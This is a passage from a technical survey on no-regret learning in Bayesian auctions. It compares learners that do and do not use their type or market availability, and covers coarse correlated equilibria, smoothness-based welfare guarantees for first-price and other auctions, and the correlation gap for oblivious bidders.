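$$T^*=\frac{54\,n^3\,|\Sigma|\,|\Theta|^2h^3}{\delta^3}\ln\frac{2}{\rho}$$

rounds. Here $n$ is the number of players, $h$ the largest possible value, $|\Theta|$ the number of type profiles and $|\Sigma|$ the number of strategy profiles. A player with $k$ actions and $K$ types has $k^K$ strategies, so $|\Sigma|$ is exponential in the number of types. For two bidders with ten bids and ten values each, there are $10^{20}$ strategy profiles. With $h=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.05$, the bound is about $1.6\times10^{30}$ rounds, which is useless in practice. It is so large because the proof waits for the type frequencies to settle separately in every pile that makes up a noticeable share of the log.

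### One learner over whole strategies

The second design treats a complete strategy, such as "bid 0.2 if the item is worth 0.5 and 0.4 if it is worth 0.9", as a single action. The learner picks a strategy, sees its type and plays the action the strategy prescribes. Its regret is how much better it would have done with the best fixed strategy. Average play approaches a CCE of the game in which players choose strategies, which Fujii calls a strategic-form CCE.

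Strategic-form CCE is a weaker condition than Bayesian CCE. The best fixed strategy combines the best fixed action for each type, so the learner's regret is the sum of its regrets for each type, and a negative regret for one type can offset a positive regret for another. In Fujii's example, a player has two equally likely types. With the first type, it earns 0 and could earn 1/2 by switching actions. With the second, it coordinates with the other player and earns 1, whereas either fixed action would earn 1/2. It earns 1/2 on average, the same as the best fixed strategy, so this is a strategic-form CCE. It isn't a Bayesian CCE, because the player could gain by deviating for the first type alone.

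With $n$ actions and $K$ types, there are $n^K$ strategies. Peng and Rubinstein (2024) note in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* that exponential weights over this set needs on the order of $K\ln n/\epsilon^2$ rounds to reach a regret of $\epsilon$. That number of rounds is manageable, but no computer could store a total for each strategy when $K$ is large.

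A strategy's total payoff is a sum over types, so its exponential weight is a product with one factor per type. Drawing a strategy in proportion to these weights is therefore the same as drawing an action for each type separately. This makes exponential weights over whole strategies equivalent to running one exponential-weights learner per type, all with the same learning rate. The difference between the two designs affects the equilibrium conditions an analyst can assume much more than it affects the software.

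### One learner that ignores its type

In the model of Hoefer and colleagues, $n$ bidders face $m$ markets, and each bidder bids in every market before chance determines which markets are open to which bidders. If a market is closed to a bidder, their bid there counts as zero, so they win and pay nothing in that market.

Write $b$ for the bids of all the bidders, $A$ for the availability and $u_i(b;A)$ for bidder $i$'s payoff. An availability-oblivious CCE is a distribution $\sigma$ over bids, independent of $A$, such that for every bidder $i$ and every fixed set of bids $b_i'$,

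$$\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[u_i(b;A)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_A\big[u_i(b_i',b_{-i};A)\big].$$

The agent that wants one unit of a good can order it at a price of 0.3 in two markets, each open half the time. If it orders in both, it gets a useful unit with probability 3/4 and pays for one unit on average, so it expects to earn 0.45. A single order would earn 0.35 and no order would earn nothing, so always ordering in both markets is an availability-oblivious CCE. But when both markets are open, the agent pays 0.6 for two units and needs only one, so a single order would have earned 0.3 more. A Bayesian CCE rules out always ordering in both markets because it lets the agent deviate in just the rounds when both are open.

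A type-aware learner with no regret for any of its types also has no regret on average against a single fixed bid. The results of Hoefer and colleagues therefore apply to markets where some bidders are oblivious and others respond to availability.

It remains to show that oblivious learners get there. A learner's regret depends on the availability that actually occurred, while the definition takes an expectation over availability. Let $\bar u_i(b)=\mathbb{E}_A[u_i(b;A)]$, and let $X_t$ be the difference between the realised and the expected gain from switching to a fixed $b_i'$ in round $t$:

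$$X_t=\big[u_i(b_i',b_{-i}^t;A^t)-u_i(b^t;A^t)\big]-\big[\bar u_i(b_i',b_{-i}^t)-\bar u_i(b^t)\big].$$

The bidders place their bids before chance determines $A^t$, and $A^t$ doesn't depend on earlier rounds. So whatever has happened up to that point, the expected value of $X_t$ is zero. The running total of the $X_t$ is then a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and it is unlikely to stray far from zero. If payoffs lie in a range of width $h$, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

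$$\Pr\Big[-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_t\ge\delta\Big]\le e^{-T\delta^2/(2h^2)}.$$

With $n$ bidders and $k$ possible sets of bids each, there are $nk$ such averages. If $T$ is at least $(2h^2/\delta^2)\ln(nk/\rho)$, then with probability at least $1-\rho$ no expected gain exceeds the corresponding realised gain by $\delta$ or more. The record of play is then an approximate availability-oblivious CCE whose error is at most the largest realised regret plus $\delta$. For ten bidders with ten options each, $h=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\rho=0.01$, about 7,400 rounds suffice. The failure probabilities have a finite sum over all $T$, so with probability one, for any fixed $\delta$, an expected gain exceeds its realised gain by $\delta$ or more at only finitely many $T$. As the regrets vanish, average play therefore approaches the set of availability-oblivious CCEs.

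This argument allows availability to be correlated between bidders or between markets within a round, although the welfare guarantees will require stronger assumptions. It doesn't allow correlation across rounds. If a market that is closed in one round is likely to be closed in the next, bids can follow the pattern, as with the alternating rival.

The same inequality gives a much better bound for one learner per type. With two bidders, ten bids and ten equally likely values, a Bayesian CCE has 200 conditions. Applying the inequality to each condition shows that about 166,000 rounds are enough to bring the sampling error below 0.1 for every value with 95% probability. The factor of $10^{20}$ in the earlier bound therefore comes from sorting the log by strategy profile, not from the learning itself.

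### The learning burden

Ten markets have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible availability sets. Suppose an agent chooses among ten bidding plans, such as ten levels at which to bid in every market, with payoffs between 0 and 1. By Hartline's bound, an oblivious learner with full feedback gets its regret down to 0.05 in about 3,700 rounds. An agent with one learner per availability set needs that many observations of each set. If each market is open half the time, a given set comes up once in 1,024 rounds on average, so the agent needs about 3.8 million rounds. At one round a minute, that is about seven years, compared with two and a half days for the oblivious learner.

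| Design | Uses its type? | Competes against | Average play approaches | Totals to store | Rounds for regret of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner per type | Yes | Best fixed action for each type | Bayesian CCE | 10,240 | 3.8 million |
| One learner over whole strategies | Yes | Best fixed strategy | Strategic-form CCE | $10^{1024}$, or 10,240 if factorised | 3.8 million |
| One oblivious learner | No | Best single action for all rounds | Availability-oblivious CCE | 10 | 3,700 |

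The type-aware learner's average regret is highest when each market is equally likely to be open or closed. If each market is open 90% of the time, all ten are open in 35% of rounds, and the agent has its 3,700 observations of that set after about 10,600 rounds. A set in which only one particular market is open comes up about once in 1.1 billion rounds. The agent will probably never learn what to do in that case, but it comes up so rarely that mistakes there lose the agent almost nothing on average.

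The comparison is also a little unfair because the oblivious learner has a weaker benchmark. With a regret of 0.05 against the best single plan, it may still earn much less than an agent that responds to availability could.

### Sharing experience between types

The figure of 3.8 million applies if the agent learns from each round only about the type it had in that round, but often it can learn about all its types. For example, a bidder in a first-price auction that knows whether a bid would have won can work out what that bid would have earned at any value, since the payoff from winning is the value minus the bid.

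Balseiro and Golrezaei (2018), in *Contextual Bandits With Cross-Learning*, study learners that use this information. With $C$ types, $k$ actions and feedback only on the action played, the total regret of the best ordinary algorithms over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{CkT}$, ignoring logarithms, while with cross-learning it grows like $\sqrt{kT}$. For 1,024 types, cross-learning therefore reduces the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret by a factor of about 1,024, which matches the oblivious learner's entire advantage. Their algorithms also beat ordinary ones in simulations on data from an advertising exchange.

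Their guarantee was weaker when other bidders could behave arbitrarily and the learner didn't know how often each of its own types would occur. *Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions* (Schneider and Zimmert, 2024) closed this gap with an algorithm that also runs fast. So the learner doesn't need a prior even over its own types.

When types are correlated, however, a cross-learner can have low regret averaged over all days without satisfying the Bayesian CCE condition for each type. If an item tends to be valuable to everybody at once, rivals' bids on a day when it is worth 0.9 to the bidder are a poor guide to their bids on a day when it is worth 0.2.

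The approach also works in simple cases where the available options change every round. *High Probability Bound for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Unknown Context Distributions* (2024) lists "sleeping bandits" as another application, where a learner picks one of the available options each round. If an option's payoff doesn't depend on which others are available, observing that payoff once is useful for every set that contains the option.

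Schwarz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets*, apply a related idea to games in which each player sees which of its actions are available and picks one. The best fixed action may be unavailable, which makes it a poor benchmark, so they use ranking regret. This compares the learner with a strategy that always plays the highest-ranked available action under the best fixed ranking. Ten actions have about 3.6 million rankings, but with full feedback the exponential-weights bound would require only about 24,000 rounds, far closer to 3,700 than to 3.8 million.

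Schwarz and colleagues also show that a player can approximate any equilibrium strategy with one weight per action, rather than a separate plan for every availability set, provided availability is independent between players. For example, when rock is unavailable, a player with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 on rock, paper and scissors plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. However, their learning algorithm is only guaranteed to reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Their players also choose a single action, whereas bidders in Hoefer and colleagues' model may want several items at once.

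### Stronger equilibria for type-aware learners

Fujii considers the Bayesian CCE unnatural in most settings, because it assumes that players must follow a recommendation after hearing it, even when deviating would increase their payoff. This is less of a problem when the CCE describes a record of past play, because nobody recommended anything. But a type-aware learner that satisfies only the coarse condition may still keep making a mistake that it could detect from its own log.

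Fujii's alternative is the communication equilibrium. A mediator asks all the players for their types and then recommends an action to each, and no player can gain by misreporting its type, disobeying the recommendation, or both. The corresponding measure for a learner is untruthful swap regret, the gain it would have made from the best rule that assigns a pretended type to each true type and a replacement to each action. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.9 might have done better by running its algorithm as if its value were 0.6 and then raising each resulting bid by 0.1. If untruthful swap regret vanishes for every player, average play approaches the set of communication equilibria, even without a mediator.

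Fujii gives an efficient algorithm whose total untruthful swap regret grows like

$$\sqrt{T\max\{\ln K,\;k\ln k\}}$$

for $K$ types and $k$ actions, and proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With ten actions, $k\ln k$ is about 23, so the number of types doesn't affect this expression until it exceeds ten billion. That corresponds to 34 markets that can each be open or closed.

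After each round, Fujii's learner receives the expected payoff of every action for every type, averaged over the other players' types given its own, but a real bidder sees only one outcome for one type. To calculate those averages, the bidder would have to know the others' strategies and be able to sample from the prior, and no-regret learning was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Peng and Rubinstein's dynamics rely on a similar assumption. They reach an approximate correlated equilibrium of a Bayesian game in $(\ln n/\epsilon^2)^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ iterations, where $n$ is the number of actions. This bound doesn't depend on the number of types, because each player runs exponential weights for every type and updates all of them in every iteration. But the work per iteration grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of types.

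The number of iterations depends heavily on the kind of equilibrium. For ten actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, their algorithm runs for about $4\times10^{23}$ iterations and guarantees that no player could gain more than 0.3 by replacing its strategies with others. If ordinary regret is enough, one exponential-weights learner per type, updated in the same way, gets every type's regret below 0.2 in about 230 iterations. So with this kind of feedback, reaching a coarse equilibrium takes few iterations even with a huge number of types.

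This no longer holds when players make several moves and get new information between them. Peng and Rubinstein prove that efficient learners then need a number of iterations that grows almost as fast as a power of the number of decision points, even for an approximate CCE. The result assumes that no reasonably fast algorithm can compute approximate Bayes-Nash equilibria. Their construction is a larger game that repeats a hard Bayesian game many times. As in ordinary games, $T$ iterations produce a mixture of only $T$ uncorrelated strategy profiles. If $T$ is small, players can work out from the early repetitions which profile is in use. This removes the correlation, so they again have to find a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. An advertiser that spreads a budget over a day of auctions, and learns during the day which ones open, also plays a game with several moves, so results for one-shot Bayesian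 games may not apply.

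## How smoothness turns no regret into a welfare guarantee

Some CCEs look absurd, but in many auctions even the worst of them isn't very wasteful. If the bidders in a first-price auction have no regret, the auction achieves at least 63% of the highest possible welfare on average, whichever CCE their play approaches. The proof only compares each bidder's payoff with what one well-chosen way of bidding would have earned, so it doesn't require solving for an equilibrium or depend on which algorithms the bidders use.

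### Welfare and the smoothness inequality

Welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs and the seller's revenue. Payments cancel out, so welfare equals the total value of the goods to the agents who get them. If an item is worth 1 to one bidder and 0.6 to another, welfare is 1 when the first bidder wins and 0.6 when the second does, whatever the winner pays.

The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium of a given kind. A price of anarchy of 2 means that every such equilibrium achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999 for Nash equilibria, but a bound on Nash equilibria is of little help if agents never reach one. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2015) showed that many existing proofs rely on the same kind of inequality, called smoothness,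 and that any bound proved this way also holds for no-regret play. In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) adapted smoothness to mechanisms, which are auctions and other rules that turn bids into allocations and payments.

Let $v$ be the list of the bidders' valuations, $b$ the list of their bids, $R(b)$ the revenue and $\mathrm{OPT}(v)$ the highest possible welfare. A mechanism is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for every $v$, each bidder $i$ has a deviation $b_i^*(v)$, possibly random, such that for all bids $b$

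$$\sum_i u_i\big(b_i^*(v),b_{-i};v_i\big)\;\ge\;\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}(v)-\mu R(b).$$

On the left, each bidder deviates alone while the others keep their bids. With $\lambda=\mu=1$, these deviations give the bidders at least as much total utility as they would get if each received its share of the best allocation at current prices. A smaller $\lambda$ or a larger $\mu$ weakens this condition.

### From regret to welfare

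Take a record of play in which no bidder's regret exceeds $\epsilon$, and write $\mathbb{E}$ for averages over the record. A random deviation is a mixture of fixed bids, so a bidder's regret against it is also at most $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(b)]\ge\mathbb{E}[u_i(b_i^*,b_{-i})]-\epsilon.$$

Adding this up over $n$ bidders and applying smoothness in every round gives

$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}[u_i(b)]\ge\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}-\mu\,\mathbb{E}[R]-n\epsilon.$$

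Now add average revenue to both sides. The left side becomes average welfare, $W$:

$$W\ge\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}+(1-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R]-n\epsilon.$$

If $\mu\le1$, the revenue term can't be negative, and dropping it leaves $W\ge\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}-n\epsilon$. If $\mu>1$, high revenue weakens the bound, so the proof has to limit revenue. A bidder that stays out earns zero, so its average payoff is at least $-\epsilon$, and its average payment exceeds the value it gets by at most $\epsilon$. Total revenue is therefore at most $W+n\epsilon$. Substituting this gives $\mu W\ge\lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}-\mu n\epsilon$. In both cases,

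$$W\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{\max\{1,\mu\}}\,\mathrm{OPT}-n\epsilon.$$

As regret vanishes, the price of anarchy is at most $\max\{1,\mu\}/\lambda$. Hoefer and colleagues give the same derivation with an error of $(n+\mu)\epsilon$ before the final division. This error term can be too small when $\mu>1$, because it doesn't count the error in the revenue bound once for every bidder. Correcting it doesn't change the bound on the price of anarchy as regret vanishes.

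Smoothness holds for every list of bids, so correlation between the bids doesn't affect the argument. But the deviation must not depend on the current bids, because ordinary regret only compares a bidder's utility with what fixed alternatives would have earned. Syrgkanis and Tardos let the deviation depend on the bidder's own current bid, which they need for sequential auctions. With that dependence, the bound covers correlated equilibria but not CCEs.

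### Bidding half one's value

In a first-price auction for one item, let each bidder's deviation be to bid half its value. Let $p$ be the highest of the original bids, which is also the revenue, and let $v_h$ be the highest value. If the bidder with value $v_h$ deviates and wins, it earns $v_h/2$, which is at least $v_h/2-p$. If it loses, some rival bid at least $v_h/2$, so $v_h/2-p$ is zero or negative, and the bidder earns zero. Either way it earns at least $v_h/2-p$. Every other bidder earns at least zero by bidding half its value, so

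$$\sum_i u_i(v_i/2,\,b_{-i};v_i)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 v_h-p\;=\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OPT}(v)-R(b).$$

The auction is therefore (1/2, 1)-smooth, and no-regret bidders achieve at least half the maximum possible welfare. If prices are usually low, the bidder with the highest value could have won cheaply, so it must already be earning a good payoff. If prices are usually high, the seller is earning a lot, and some bidder must value the item enough to keep paying.

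A random bid gives a better bound. Syrgkanis and Tardos have the bidder with the highest value draw a bid $x$ between 0 and $(1-1/e)v_h$ with density $1/(v_h-x)$. A higher bid leaves a smaller profit, and the density rises at exactly the rate that offsets this. Against a highest rival bid of $p$, the expected payoff is at least

$$\int_p^{(1-1/e)v_h}(v_h-x)\,\frac{1}{v_h-x}\,dx=\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v_h-p.$$

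The auction is therefore $(1-1/e,1)$-smooth, which guarantees about 63% of the possible welfare, or a price of anarchy of about 1.58.

The error term can matter a lot in practice. Suppose the item is worth 1 to the highest-value bidder, and each of ten bidders has a regret of 0.05. The general bound then guarantees welfare of only 0.63 − 0.5, or 0.13. But if nobody bids above their value, payoffs are never negative, so only the highest-value bidder's regret counts, and the guarantee is 0.58.

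*The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) lists the best possible welfare guarantees for a single-item first-price auction. The guarantee is $1-1/e$, or about 63% of the optimal welfare, for Bayesian CCEs and $1-1/e^2$, or about 86%, for Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values. An analyst who gives up the Bayes-Nash assumption therefore loses about 23 percentage points of guaranteed welfare in this auction.

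### Other mechanisms

| Mechanism | $(\lambda,\mu)$ | Guarantee for no-regret play |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | $(1-1/e,\;1)$ | 63% of the best welfare |
| All-pay auction | $(1/2,\;1)$ | 50% of the best welfare |
| Proportional bandwidth allocation | $(2-\sqrt3,\;1)$ | 27% of the best welfare |
| Congestion game with linear costs | $(5/3,\;1/3)$ | At most 2.5 times the lowest total cost |

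In an all-pay auction, all bidders pay their bids, even if they lose. The bidder with the highest value, $v_h$, can deviate to a bid drawn uniformly between 0 and $v_h$. This bidder wins with probability at least $1-p/v_h$ and pays $v_h/2$ on average, so their expected payoff is at least $v_h/2-p$.

With proportional bandwidth allocation, each user pays its bid and gets a share of capacity equal to its share of the total bids. Johari and Tsitsiklis had proved a 75% welfare guarantee, but only for users who know one another's valuations and play a Nash equilibrium without randomising. The much lower guarantee of 27% also holds with learning and private information.

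Congestion games use a version of smoothness for costs. Let $K$ be the total cost of the current choices and $K^*$ the lowest possible total. Smoothness requires that the costs drivers would incur by each switching alone to their route in the lowest-cost outcome sum to at most $\lambda K^*+\mu K$. If no driver has regret, the average total cost is at most the average of that sum. Rearranging gives an average cost of at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the minimum, which is 5/2 here.

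Second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, are not smooth. Suppose a bidder with value 0.1 always bids 1, and a bidder with value 1 always bids 0. The first bidder wins for free, and the second would have to pay 1 to win. Neither has any regret, but welfare is only 10% of the maximum. Syrgkanis and Tardos prove a guarantee of 50% under the extra assumption that the algorithms don't bid more than the item is worth to their bidders.

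The table also assumes that bidders care only about their average payoff. If they dislike risk, the first-price guarantee barely changes, but the all-pay auction has no guarantee, even with three bidders, as *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (2018) shows.

### Many markets at once

Bidders often use several markets at once, and no single operator controls them all. Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that if each market is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth and the bidders have XOS valuations, then the markets together are $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth. An XOS valuation is the maximum of several additive valuations, each of which adds up separate values for the outcomes in each market. For example, if a bidder wants one unit and can buy it in either of two markets, its valuation is the maximum of two additive valuations, one that counts only the first market and one that counts only the second.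 Every valuation with diminishing returns is XOS.

The proof starts from the best overall allocation. For each bidder, it uses the additive valuation that equals the bidder's true value for its part of that allocation. The bidder then deviates in each market as if this were its real valuation. The additive valuation never exceeds the true one, so the deviation earns at least as much as the additive valuation implies. Adding up the smoothness inequalities of the separate markets gives the same inequality for all of them together.

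For example, two bidders each want one item. Item A is worth 1 to the first bidder and 0.9 to the second, and item B is worth 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The best allocation gives B to the first bidder and A to the second, for a welfare of 1.7. The first bidder deviates by bidding 0.4 for B and nothing for A, and the second by bidding 0.45 for A and nothing for B. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the prices before either deviation, the bidders would earn at least $0.4-p_B$ and $0.45-p_A$ respectively. These bounds add up to 0.85 minus the revenue, where 0.85 is half the best welfare.

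The random bids raise the guarantee for simultaneous first-price auctions to 63%. Earlier work had guaranteed 25%, and *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (2012) raised this to 50% and then to 63%. No higher guarantee is possible, even for Nash equilibria. Roughgarden and colleagues describe a market with $n$ identical items and $n$ bidders, who each want one item and can bid on only one. In one equilibrium, every bidder picks an item at random. With two bidders, half the time they pick the same item and the other goes unsold, so average welfare is 1.5 out of 2. As $n$ grows, the share of items sold falls towards $1-1/e$, or about 63%.

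The proof also makes the learning problem much easier because, as Hoefer and colleagues point out, the welfare bound only needs no regret against the deviations used in the proof. A bidder in twenty markets can't track every combination of bids, but one that wants a single item could choose among 21 plans: bid half its value in one of the markets, or bid nothing. With full feedback and payoffs between 0 and 1, exponential weights reduces the regret against these plans to 0.05 in about 4,900 rounds.

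The result fails when goods in different markets are worth more together than apart. A haulier that needs slots on both legs of a route may win and pay for only one, which is useless without the other. With many such complementary goods, equilibria of simultaneous first-price auctions can achieve less than 1% of the possible welfare. Roughgarden and colleagues explain that no auction format with a manageable number of bids can guarantee a fixed share of the possible welfare for arbitrary valuations.

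### When types change every round

With several markets, a bidder's deviation depends on the other bidders' types, since these determine which item it gets in the best allocation. A bidder that knows only its own type can't carry out this deviation. Instead, it can draw the others' types at random and deviate as if they were the real ones.

Let $\theta$ be the actual types and $\hat\theta$ an independent draw from the same prior. In a Bayesian CCE, no type gains from any fixed bid, so none gains from a random one either. Averaging over the equilibrium's strategies $s$ and over both draws, Hartline and colleagues obtain

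$$\begin{aligned}\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s(\theta);\theta_i)\big]&\ge\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[u_i\big(b_i^*(\theta_i,\hat\theta_{-i}),s_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\theta_i\big)\big]\\&=\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[u_i\big(b_i^*(\hat\theta),s_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\hat\theta_i\big)\big]\\&\ge\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{OPT}(\hat\theta)]-\mu\,\mathbb{E}[R(s(\theta))].\end{aligned}$$

The last line applies smoothness to the imagined types and the actual bids. Adding revenue then gives the same guarantee as before, $\lambda/\max\{1,\mu\}$ of the average optimal welfare. The learners never draw the imagined types and don't need to know the prior, because a learner with no regret against every fixed bid also has no regret against every random mixture of those bids.

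The equality in the second line needs types that are independent across agents. It replaces bidder $i$'s actual type with an imagined one and leaves the others' bids alone, which changes nothing on average if those bids carry no information about bidder $i$'s type. Suppose that an item is worth 1 to both bidders or 0 to both, with equal odds, and that the rival bids 0.6 when it is worth 1 and 0 otherwise. A bidder that deviates to half its value never earns anything, because it faces a bid of 0.6 whenever the item is worth 1. After the replacement, however, a value of 1 is paired with a rival bid of 0 in a quarter of cases, so the deviation's expected payoff is calculated as 0.125 when it is actually 0.

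In a single first-price auction, the proof doesn't need this step because the deviation depends only on the bidder's own value, so the 63% guarantee holds even when values are correlated. With many markets, correlation can make the losses arbitrarily large as the numbers of bidders and items grow. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, notes that smooth games have no general guarantee for correlated types.

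The proof also assumes that learners respond to their types. An oblivious learner has no regret only relative to bids that ignore its availability, so the proof for such learners needs a different deviation and gives a weaker guarantee.

### Revenue, division and actual play

A welfare guarantee does not determine how much the seller earns. An item worth 0.8 to the winner adds 0.8 to welfare whether it sells for 0.1 or 0.7, so revenue must be analyzed separately.

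The guarantee also doesn't determine how the bidders divide the gains. If two bidders value an item equally, welfare is the same whether they take turns winning or one of them wins nearly every time. Bidders also can't compete for goods they can't pay for, so Syrgkanis and Tardos cap each bidder's value at its budget when they calculate the best possible welfare. A market can then meet the guarantee while bidders with little money get almost nothing.

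The bound covers the worst CCE for the worst possible values, so it does not predict what learners will actually do, and typical play may be much better. In congestion games, Piliouras and colleagues show that the pure Nash equilibria that produce the 5/2 figure are unstable, so typical learners move away from them. In *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2023) prove a better welfare bound for one variant of gradient descent, whose average play still approaches the set of CCEs.

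The ratio can change even when behavior doesn't. Suppose the drivers in a congestion game have a total cost of 5 in the worst equilibrium and 2 in the best outcome, so the ratio is 2.5. A fixed subsidy that lowers the total by 1.9 in every outcome doesn't affect anyone's choice of road, but the costs become 3.1 and 0.1, and the ratio rises to 31. Piliouras and colleagues use this kind of shift to construct games with two drivers and two routes each in which the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Every road's cost is positive and rises linearly with traffic, but the standard bound of 5/2 doesn't apply because the cost formulas include negative constants.

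## What welfare is guaranteed when the learner ignores availability

In simultaneous first-price auctions for goods with diminishing returns, agents that ignore availability achieve at least 40% of the highest possible welfare, compared with 63% for type-aware agents. Both figures assume that each bidder's access to each market is independent. The share can fall towards zero if the goods don't have diminishing returns, or if types determine more than which markets are open.

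### The two markets solved

In the two-market example, the agent wants one unit, worth 1 to it, at a price $p$, and each market is open half the time. A type-aware agent gets a unit with probability 3/4 and earns $\tfrac34(1-p)$ on average.

An oblivious agent earns $\tfrac12(1-p)$ from a single order, where $p$ is the price. If it orders in both markets, it gets at least one unit with probability 3/4 but pays for one unit on average, so it earns $\tfrac34-p$. The second order raises its earnings only if $p$ is below 1/2.

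| Price | Type-aware payoff | Payoff from one order | Payoff from two orders | Oblivious agent's chance of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

At a price of 0.4, the oblivious agent orders in both markets and earns 0.1 less than the type-aware one. Welfare doesn't change, because the 0.1 goes to the sellers as payment for a spare unit, which the agent buys a quarter of the time. At a price of 0.6, spare units are too expensive, so the agent orders in only one market and often finds it closed while the other is open. Welfare then falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

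Extra markets do little for the oblivious agent. After $r$ orders, another one costs $p/2$ on average and supplies the agent's only unit with probability $2^{-r}/2$, so the agent stops ordering once $2^{-r}\le p$. At a price of 0.4, it stops at two orders and still earns 0.35 even with twenty markets. A type-aware agent with twenty markets almost always finds one open and earns 0.60.

Posted prices have no welfare guarantee, since a price above every buyer's value would stop all trade and raise no revenue. In an auction, prices are high only if rivals bid high, and the rivals' payments count towards welfare. The guarantees below therefore apply to smooth mechanisms.

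### The correlation gap

The type-aware agent coordinates its purchases, so it never buys in both markets. An oblivious agent can't do this, because its orders go through or fail depending on market states it hasn't looked at. The correlation gap measures how much value an agent can lose by not coordinating. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues introduced it in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009) to study how badly a planner could go wrong by treating customers as independent. Their planner knows how often each customer will need service but not which customers will need it together.

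For an agent buying items, fix the probability $x_j$ of getting each item $j$. Then compare the best coordinated purchases that have these probabilities with independent ones:

$$\frac{\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D}[v(S)]}{\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mathrm{ind}}[v(S)]}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of items the agent gets, and $D$ ranges over all joint distributions under which the agent gets item $j$ with probability $x_j$. The correlation gap $\gamma$ of a class of valuations is the highest value this ratio can take.

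Suppose an agent wants one of $m$ items and gets each with probability $1/m$. Perfect coordination gives it exactly one item every time, for a value of 1, but with independent draws it gets nothing with probability $(1-1/m)^m$.

| Items | Value with independent draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 1.58 |

The ratio is 4/3 for two items and rises towards $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, as the number of items grows. This agent is the worst case among those with monotone submodular valuations. Under such valuations, an extra item never lowers the value of a bundle and adds less the more the agent already has. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2026), in *Counterexample to a conjecture on the pairwise independent correlation gap using AI*, cite the bound $1/(1-(1-1/m)^m)$ for all such valuations of $m$ items.

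Kodric (2017), in *Incentives in Dynamic Markets*, gives a short proof of the $e/(e-1)$ limit. Suppose the coordinated agent gets one of $k$ bundles, ordered from most to least valuable, with probabilities $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$. The independent agent picks a bundle at random for each item separately, and gets the item if that bundle contains it. Now suppose we go down the list, tossing for bundle $i$ a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha_i$, and stop at the first heads. Diminishing returns imply that the independent agent's expected value is at least the expected value of the bundle where we stop, counting zero if no coin lands heads. Because we tend to stop early in the list, where the bundles are more valuable, that expected value is at least the coordinated agent's average value times the probability of any heads. This probability is $1-\prod_i(1-\alpha_i)$, which is at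 least $1-(1-1/k)^k$ and so more than $1-1/e$.

If an agent's values add up across items, the gap is 1. The agent loses nothing by being oblivious, because its best bid in one market doesn't depend on whether the others are open, and it pays nothing for a bid in a closed market. At the other extreme, suppose an agent needs all $m$ items and gets each with probability 1/2. It gets the full set with probability 1/2 under perfect coordination but only $2^{-m}$ under independent draws, so the gap is $2^{m-1}$.

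Ramachandra and Natarajan had conjectured that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 if the agent may use any distribution in which every two items are independent. GPT-5.5 Pro found a counterexample with five items. Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, then proved that 4/3 holds for four items but that the worst case approaches $e/(e-1)$ as the number of items grows. So with many markets, the worst-case ratio under pairwise independence can be nearly as large as under full independence.

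### From a type-aware deviation to an oblivious one

Hoefer and colleagues first consider markets that are open to each bidder with some fixed probability, independently across both bidders and markets. If every market is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth and the valuations have a correlation gap of $\gamma$, they prove that oblivious no-regret bidders achieve average welfare of at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{\gamma\,\max\{1,\mu\}}\;\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{OPT}],$$

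where OPT is the welfare of the best allocation for somebody who can see which markets are open to whom. Type-aware bidders have the same guarantee without the $\gamma$.

The proof needs a deviation that ignores availability. Hoefer and colleagues derive one from Syrgkanis and Tardos's deviation for type-aware bidders. In that deviation, a bidder imagines the others' types (here, which markets are open to them) and bids for its own part of the best allocation. All its bids come from a single imagined allocation, so they are consistent with one another.

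The oblivious version builds the bids one market at a time:

1. The bidder assumes that market $j$ is open to it.
2. It draws all other availabilities at random, including its own access to the other markets.
3. It works out what the type-aware bidder would bid in market $j$ in that case, and places that bid.
4. It makes fresh draws for the next market.

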